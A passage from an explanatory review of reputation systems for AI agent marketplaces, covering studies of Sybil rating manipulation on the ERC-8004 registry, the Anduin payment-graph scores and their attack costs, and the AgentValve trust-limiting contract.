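For an agent with four ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 130 (5 × 90 − 4 × 80) raises the mean to 90, and one of −320 lowers it to 0. A long record doesn't protect an agent, because the attacker can post a more extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean to 0.

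If ratings can't exceed 100, the attacker needs several of them. The number is:

ratings of 100 needed = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. With 1,000 ratings averaging 80, it would need 1,000 ratings of 100.

Most agents have few ratings. Rated agents average 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues looked only at tags that seemed to use a hundred-point scale. On each chain, the median agent needed one rating of 100 to raise its mean to 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

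When a seller's mean rating is near the top of the scale, bad-mouthing can move it more than ballot stuffing can. If a seller has ten ratings averaging 95, one false rating of 0 lowers the mean to 86.4, and it then takes four ratings of 100 to bring it back to 90.

These attacks work only if the buyer includes the attacker's account in the calculation. A buyer that counts only raters it already trusts is safe from strangers, but those raters may never have rated the seller.

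### Ratings without evidence of a purchase

On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because raters might have bought something without saying so, Xiong and colleagues also checked which raters on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses, in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

The other raters may have been honest. They could have tried a free service, paid in another currency or used a different wallet. But a buyer can't tell them apart from raters who never used the service.

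Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 (41%) had no link to a registration file at the end of the study. The registry gave buyers no description of these agents and no address for reaching them, which makes their ratings harder to explain as feedback from ordinary customers.

### What manipulation costs

The median network fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needs only one rating of 100 to pass 90, so these fees are also the median costs of the attack.

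Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a rating on Base with the payments that agents there had received. Among agents to which they could trace at least one payment, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. The true amounts may be higher, because they excluded payments to shared wallets and through escrow.

The comparison shows that fees are no real obstacle to manipulation, but it doesn't show that manipulation is profitable. The $0.70 is the total the median agent had received, not the extra income a better score would bring. An attacker also gains nothing unless buyers act on the score, and the study didn't test whether they do.

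*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer that bases payment decisions directly on a reputation score can put any amount at risk, because the reputation mechanism doesn't cap the payment.

### Identifying Sybil raters

The ban on rating one's own agent applies only to certain accounts, so an owner can get around it by putting a little money in a new wallet and rating from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing the account that first sent money to each rater. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked raters on different chains when the same account had funded them. They flagged 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

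A shared funder is a reason to suspect that one party controls the wallets, but it doesn't prove it. The method excludes smart contracts as funders but not ordinary accounts. Exchanges often pay customers from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could end up in one group. Customers of a platform that sets up a wallet for each of them could also be grouped together.

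On Base, 770 ratings came with proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. Of the 770, 669 included a payment identifier that matches a real transaction, nearly always a payment into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. So at least 600 or so of the flagged ratings point to real payments. Those payments could be owners buying from their own agents, or they could come from genuine customers whose wallets were funded from the same source. A rater could also have copied somebody else's identifier, because the contract doesn't check that the rater made the payment.

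The method can also miss Sybil identities. The main method excludes funding that comes through a smart contract, which is how one operator on Base funded 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing after that. An owner could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source.

The raters' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain. About 73% of those ratings were 70. This looks automated, but 70 is an odd rating to choose for ballot stuffing. An automated testing service using several wallets could leave a similar pattern.

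### What remains without the flagged ratings

Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings and recalculated each agent's mean.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. On Ethereum, they were concentrated on agents with a listed service, 81% of which had at least one flagged rating. That would make sense if owners were promoting agents they wanted to sell. On Base, the flagged ratings covered nearly every kind of agent, including those with no file.

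If the method wrongly flags many honest raters, these figures overstate the damage. Even so, a buyer who excludes raters with a shared funder will find few rated agents left on BNB Smart Chain or Base.

Without ground truth, the study comes closest to measuring ranking accuracy when it compares the scores of agents rated on two chains. If both scores reflected quality, they should tend to agree. The rank correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base. Neither differed significantly from zero. This may be partly because nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare. The comparison also relies on owners' own declarations that two registrations belong to the same agent.

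### Was the registry meant to provide a score?

De Rossi and colleagues warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the unfiltered mean, and they never presented it as a finished score. They expected "many players to build reputation systems" on the public data. By that standard, the registry works because it records feedback in a common format, and the unfiltered mean is a poor test of it.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this intention but reply that the expected systems for judging raters haven't emerged, and that any outside scorer must still use the same ratings. Existing outside scorers address only part of the problem. Quicknode (2026) describes an explorer that counts only unrevoked values between 0 and 100 with approved tags. This excludes revenue figures and extreme numbers, but not a false rating of 100.

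*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* combines an agent's ratings across blockchains. It halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only to scores based on at least 1,024 ratings. An attacker could post 1,024 ratings for about $2.76 at the median fee on Base. TAP also adds a lasting penalty for misconduct, which would make cheating less worthwhile if someone reliably detects it.

Public ratings may also miss much of what agents know about one another. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no feedback by 9 June 2026 and that agents rarely rated other agents. In the follow-up discussion, a reader suggested that agents might be judging one another privately. The missing ratings therefore don't show that agents ignore reputation, but a newcomer to the market can't use private judgments.

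### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that directories can hide empty registrations. They also recommend giving each tag a fixed unit and range, and reserving one tag for an overall rating. These changes would fix most of the scale problem without anyone having to identify cheats.

One proposal for making scores harder to move is to replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean and limit how much one rater can contribute. On Base, a single rater had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median resists one extreme value, but an attacker can still control it by using more accounts than there are honest raters, so three fake accounts are enough when an agent has two honest ratings.

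They also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify. That would stop people from rating agents they had never dealt with, but it wouldn't stop owners from buying from their own agents. Ramji and colleagues address this problem with a score based only on payments. Xiong and colleagues suggest making influence more expensive as the value at risk rises, either by requiring raters to put up a stake or by giving more weight to those who have paid more.

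Finally, Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the influence of each group of wallets with a common funder, and extending the ban on self-rating to the owner's whole group. If the rule became public, attackers could fund their wallets separately. Honest users who funded their wallets from the same large exchange might also have to share one group's limit. Xiong and colleagues leave it to future work to test their proposals against attackers who adapt and to measure the effects on new agents.

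### Later counts and revisions

The registries have grown quickly since May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a study from June, analysed 386,665 identities. By early December, ASPERN counted 2,361,344 registrations and 912,753 ratings. Growth may not explain all of the difference from Xiong's counts, because ASPERN may cover more chains.

The number of readable files has grown more slowly than the number of registrations. ASPERN's *Counterparty check* gives an undated snapshot of 620,765 registrations, of which 201,488 had a readable file. ASPERN's *Overview* gives another, with 941,317 registrations and 203,619 readable files. The second snapshot has about 320,000 more registrations but only about 2,100 more readable files, although ASPERN may not yet have read all the new registrations.

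Ratings also remain concentrated. In the December count, ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 217,906 of the 236,855 rated agents, or 92%, had only one rater. For those agents, one account would still determine the score if a median replaced the mean. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) likewise found many visible identities but limited services and reputation.

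*SoK* (2026), a survey from October, lists the ERC-8004 standard as a draft in which evidence linking feedback to completed work is optional. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry on the three main networks during their study, and the developers' notes in *erc 8004 contracts* describe that part of the standard as still under discussion. Later proposals in the De Rossi and colleagues thread include having several validators check the same work and labelling each result by the type of check. The labels would show a buyer whether a validator had repeated the forecaster's calculation or only given an opinion of it.

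## Ratings drawn from payment records

A rating costs almost nothing to post, and Xiong and colleagues found that few raters on Base had ever sent the kind of payment x402 uses. A reputation system could ignore volunteered ratings and use buyers' payments as evidence instead. Payments can also be faked, since an owner who pays their own seller loses only the network fee. A score can resist manipulation if it counts only payments that an attacker can't get back, such as those made to someone else's business.

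*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025), an early proposal of this kind, treats each x402 payment as an endorsement and weights it by the payer's reputation. In its example, 10,000 new accounts pay a spam service and 50 established traders pay a good one. The new accounts have no reputation, so their payments add nothing to the spam service's rating. The traders' reputations have to come from outside sources, such as their trading results or social media accounts.

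The formula averages over a seller's payers, so payments from new accounts lower the score of a seller with reputable customers. If one trusted buyer has paid a forecaster $100, a rival could roughly halve the forecaster's score by sending it seven $1 payments from new accounts. Shi and Joo don't mention this weakness, and they give no numerical test.

Ramji and colleagues at Circle went further with Anduin, which they supported with a proof and a test on real data. They collected records of 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million, between 162,882 buyers and 50,390 sellers. They argue that volunteered ratings are too rare to use, citing Xiong and colleagues for a total below 4,000. That total fits Xiong and colleagues' count for Ethereum, but their counts for BNB Smart Chain and Base are much larger.

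### The payment graph

Anduin scores sellers separately for each buyer, starting from the sellers the buyer has already paid. It links every buyer to the sellers that buyer paid in the past 90 days and weights each link, for example by the total amount paid.

Suppose the orchard's agent buys forecasts from a seller called P. Other buyers that have paid P are the orchard's *co-users*. A *candidate* is a seller that a co-user has paid but the orchard's agent has never used. Every candidate is therefore three links away from the orchard's agent, through P and then a co-user. Anduin doesn't score sellers that it can't reach this way.

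### Three ways to score a candidate

Suppose the orchard's agent has paid P $4. A vineyard's agent has paid $8 to P and $8 to a candidate, F. A golf course's agent has paid P and F $1 each. Anduin's three scores for F are 4, 5 and 8.

The *flow score* is the maximum flow from the orchard's agent to F. The vineyard's route could carry 8 and the golf course's 1, but both begin with the orchard's $4 link to P, so F scores 4. No candidate can score more than the orchard's agent has spent in total. This makes the score hard to inflate, but many candidates reach the same limit. In the real data, 78% of buyers had candidates with tied scores.

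The *sum score* lets each co-user use the whole $4 link separately. The vineyard's agent contributes 4 and the golf course's agent 1, so F scores 5. A second customer now adds to the score even when the first has used up the link.

The *amplified score* multiplies the capacity of the $4 link by the number of co-users that have paid both P and F, and those co-users share the result. With two such co-users, the capacity is 8. Under the sum score, the vineyard's agent could use only 4 of its 8, but now it can use the rest. The two co-users' links could carry 9 in total, so the shared capacity of 8 is the limit.

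### What a fake seller has to pay

Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three scores, a fake seller can't score more than its owner has paid to honest sellers, however many Sybil identities the owner creates.

Suppose an attacker sets up a fake forecaster and 200 buyer accounts. Each account pays P one cent, $2 in all, and then pays the fake forecaster $1,000, which returns to the attacker. No honest buyer has paid the fake forecaster, so every route to it runs from P through one of the 200 accounts. The links between P and those accounts form a cut with a total capacity of $2, so the flow score can't exceed 2. The amplified score has the same limit, because it raises the capacity of the orchard's link to P but doesn't change the links in this cut. Under the sum score, each account can contribute no more than the cent it paid P.

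Extra accounts can still help the attacker reach the limit. One account that pays P $9 gives the fake forecaster a sum score of only 4, because the orchard's own link to P is worth $4. Three accounts that pay P $3 each give it a score of 9.

The limit applies to the attacker's score, but the attacker wants a high rank, and the cost of a high rank depends on the honest sellers' scores. To overtake F, the attacker has to pay P more than $5 under the sum score and more than $8 under the amplified score. Under the flow score, the attacker can only tie with F, which costs $4. First place costs more under the amplified score in this example because amplification raises the honest seller's score without raising the attacker's limit.

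### Replaying a real market

To test the scores, Ramji and colleagues calculated them from the payment records for the 90 days before 21 June 2026 and checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They then added a fake seller to the same records, allowed it any number of Sybil buyers, and calculated the least its owner would have to spend to reach a given rank.

Researchers have tested reputation systems by replaying past transactions since at least 2011, when *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove) tested a maximum-flow design on 8.9 million feedback records from eBay's British site. The system links buyers and sellers by the value of their successful sales, and flags a new sale if the maximum flow between the buyer and seller is less than the price. Post and colleagues built the network from a random 80% of the records and replayed the rest. Among users with at least five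 transactions, the system wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of good sales, depending on the product category. When they simulated cheating by 1% of users, no cheater could steal more than the value of their own earlier successful sales.

Their split was random, so the network included some sales made after the ones it was used to judge. Ramji and colleagues split the records by date, which is closer to the conditions in a live system.

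A replay preserves details that the author of a scripted market has to invent, such as how unevenly buyers spend and how many customers two sellers share. But the buyers in these records never saw Anduin's scores, so the test can't show how the scores would have affected what they bought, or how those purchases would have changed later scores.

### Accuracy and attack cost

The table compares Anduin's scores with three simpler ones. For both the accuracy and cost figures, Anduin weights each link by dollars paid plus network fees. The costs are for reaching the given rank with all 813 buyers in the test.

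| Score | Next seller ranked first (P@1) | AUC | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | 0.81 | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | 0.75 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | 0.88 | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | 0.76 | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | 0.87 | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | 0.87 | $8,259 | $554 |

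Buyers had about 380 candidates each, so a random guess would put the right seller first well under 1% of the time. The amplified score ranked the right seller first for 22.8% of buyers, and counting co-users did so for 23.2%. That difference is three or four buyers and could easily be chance. But reaching first place cost 23 times as much under the amplified score as under the co-user count, so the amplified score gives much better protection for about the same accuracy.

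When the ranking counts all customers, a top-ten place costs an attacker only $848. First place would take 12.8 million network fees, which makes this ranking look the safest in the first cost column. The paper defines the score as the number of different customers but labels it "payments received" in the results, which fits the 12.8 million better. Ranking by co-users' spending offers almost no protection, because an attacker can make one tiny payment to P and then a huge one to itself.

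The paper's introduction reports an attack cost of $8,259, or 20% of the tested buyers' spending, alongside an accuracy of 23.6%. That accuracy comes from weighting links by the logarithm of dollars, and the paper gives no attack cost for those weights. The most accurate version, at 25.5%, counts the different days on which a buyer paid a seller. Ramji and colleagues left it out of the cost comparison because an attacker would also have to wait, and they could not price the delay.

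#### Attacking only the largest buyers

An attacker can take first place by targeting only the highest-spending of the 813 buyers. The next table shows how much this costs.

| Buyers targeted | Their spending over 90 days | Cost when counting co-users | Cost under the amplified score | Amplified cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 | 2% |
| 10 largest | $22,981 | $14 | $4,138 | 18% |
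| 79 largest | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 | 15% |
| All 813 | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 | 20% |

The largest buyer accounts for 31% of the group's spending, but an attacker can capture first place on its list for only $291. The attacker would make a profit if the buyer kept spending at the same rate and moved 3% of its purchases to the fake seller. A candidate's score also depends on how much its other customers have paid, so a buyer that spends a lot isn't necessarily expensive to target. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how safe a particular buyer is.

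### What the test leaves out

Anduin's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts buyers' choices, which may differ from what serves buyers well. If the orchard's agent pays for an invented forecast, the payment still raises the seller's score for the next 90 days, because the payment record contains no complaints. In Post and colleagues' design, by contrast, only sales with positive feedback add to the network. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, and they may help explain why counting days worked best. However, 51% of the buyer–seller pairs in Anduin's data had only one payment.

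The test covered only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day records, who made up 0.6% of buyers and about 1% of spending. Only 3,656 buyers bought anything in the following 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new seller that at least two buyers had already paid. These 813 were unusually active, so Anduin may work less well for buyers with shorter histories. A buyer with no purchases gets no scores, and a new seller has none until a co-user pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved sellers.

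The proof also does not cover build-up-and-cheat attacks, because it assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's seller. The theorem therefore gives no limit on how much a forecaster with a genuine score can steal.

Another assumption is that the attacker doesn't own any seller the buyer already uses. Suppose the orchard's agent has bought $10 of honest forecasts from a seller that the attacker owns. Each Sybil buyer can then pay $10 to that seller and $10 to a second, fake seller, and the attacker gets all of it back. Under the sum and amplified formulas, 100 such buyers would give the fake seller a score of 1,000 for a few dollars in fees. The flow score would still limit these routes to a total of 10. One honest sale to the buyer is therefore enough for an attacker to get around the sum and amplified scores, the most accurate of Anduin's, while the flow score, the least accurate,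 keeps much of its protection.

The estimated attack costs may also be too high, because they count every dollar paid to an honest seller as lost. A dishonest forecaster that needs to buy weather data anyway could buy it from its target's suppliers and promote itself at little extra cost.

### Are the payments real purchases?

If the records already contain fake trade, a replay will treat some of it as honest. Ling, Zhou and colleagues examined 137 million x402 payments made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026 (*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, 2026). They classed 21.2% as fictitious because an account paid itself or the money never left a closed group. Another 63.8% were between linked accounts, which usually had a common funder. In one group, 337 accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the money went back to the account that had funded them.

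As with the registry's raters, a shared funder doesn't prove fraud. Ling and colleagues say only that payments within a linked group can't count as independent purchases. They could trace just $187,861 from buyers outside the seller's group to services listed in Coinbase's public directory. Independent trade could be worth anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million, out of a total of $44.1 million.

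These shares don't apply directly to Anduin's data. Nearly all the self-payments came from a campaign in November 2025, before Anduin's records begin. Ramji and colleagues removed self-payments anyway, but not payments within linked groups. Accounts that pay only their owner's seller do little harm to the scores, because no route leads from them to other sellers. But if an owner gradually moves its accounts from one of its sellers to another, the early moves make the later ones easy to predict, and the test would count those correct predictions as accuracy.

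Anduin also needs sellers to have customers in common. Among the 40 addresses that received the most payments in Ling's data, the typical pair shared no payers.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a second check done for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of x402 payments. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two accounts, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which together made up about half the value. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of the rest appeared to come from AI agents. The test excludes accounts that always pay the same price, so it would miss an agent that buys the same forecast every night. Still, much of what Anduin learned to predict may be the behaviour of simple scripts.

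### Limiting payments instead of ranking sellers

Anduin helps a buyer choose a seller but doesn't limit how much the buyer can lose to that seller. *AgentValve*, from October 2026, proposes a smart contract that refuses a payment unless the trust between the two parties is enough to cover it.

Suppose the orchard's agent trusts P up to $10, P trusts F up to $6, and the orchard's agent wants to pay F $5. The contract checks that both links have $5 free, sends the payment and reserves $5 on each link. Only $1 is now free between P and F, so a second $5 payment along this route has to wait. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

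- After good feedback, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth $5 from the orchard's agent to F.
- After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, it only frees the reserved trust.
- After bad feedback, it permanently removes $5 from both links.

Post and colleagues had already designed reservations and feedback rules of this kind for a marketplace with a central operator. AgentValve runs them on a blockchain, and buyers or outside services search for the routes.

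The guarantee again comes from a cut, here the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of those links. In the earlier maximum-flow example, F and its 200 Sybils could each score 7, which put 1,407 at risk. With reservations, all 201 share the same 7. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, the amount at risk stayed at this limit, while under two simple scoring rules it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils. Since the limit follows from the design, the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

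Unlike Anduin's theorem, this limit also covers sellers that have earned trust honestly. A forecaster with $100 of trust from honest agents can steal at most $100 at once. It can steal again later if it earns new trust, or if its victims don't notice the fraud before the deadline, because the contract then frees the reserved trust.

AgentValve still relies on buyers' feedback, so bad-mouthing remains possible. A malicious buyer first has to gain trust by paying honest sellers, and the contract limits the length of each route. If routes can have up to six links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents. The attack may cost less than this implies, because a seller might refund the payment without removing the trust it created.

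The system relies on "TrustRoots", agents that everyone assumes to be honest, to bring in newcomers. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust from a TrustRoot. This fee is similar to the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick considered. A new buyer can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot without paying a fee.

The main practical problem is that a young market has too few links. *AgentValve* built a test network from Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents, counting every transfer as a satisfied purchase. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. In a sample of 100 payment requests between owners connected by some route, the system approved at most 50, and 44 exceeded what the network could carry regardless of route limits. Only 1.8% of all possible buyer–seller pairs had a route, so the system would refuse nearly every payment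 to a randomly chosen seller. Removing the five most important links cut off 30% of the connected pairs. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, the system could approve every request.

Approving a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, and longer routes cost more. Since a typical x402 payment is about a cent, the orchard's agent might use AgentValve before prepaying for a whole frost season, but not before buying one night's forecast.
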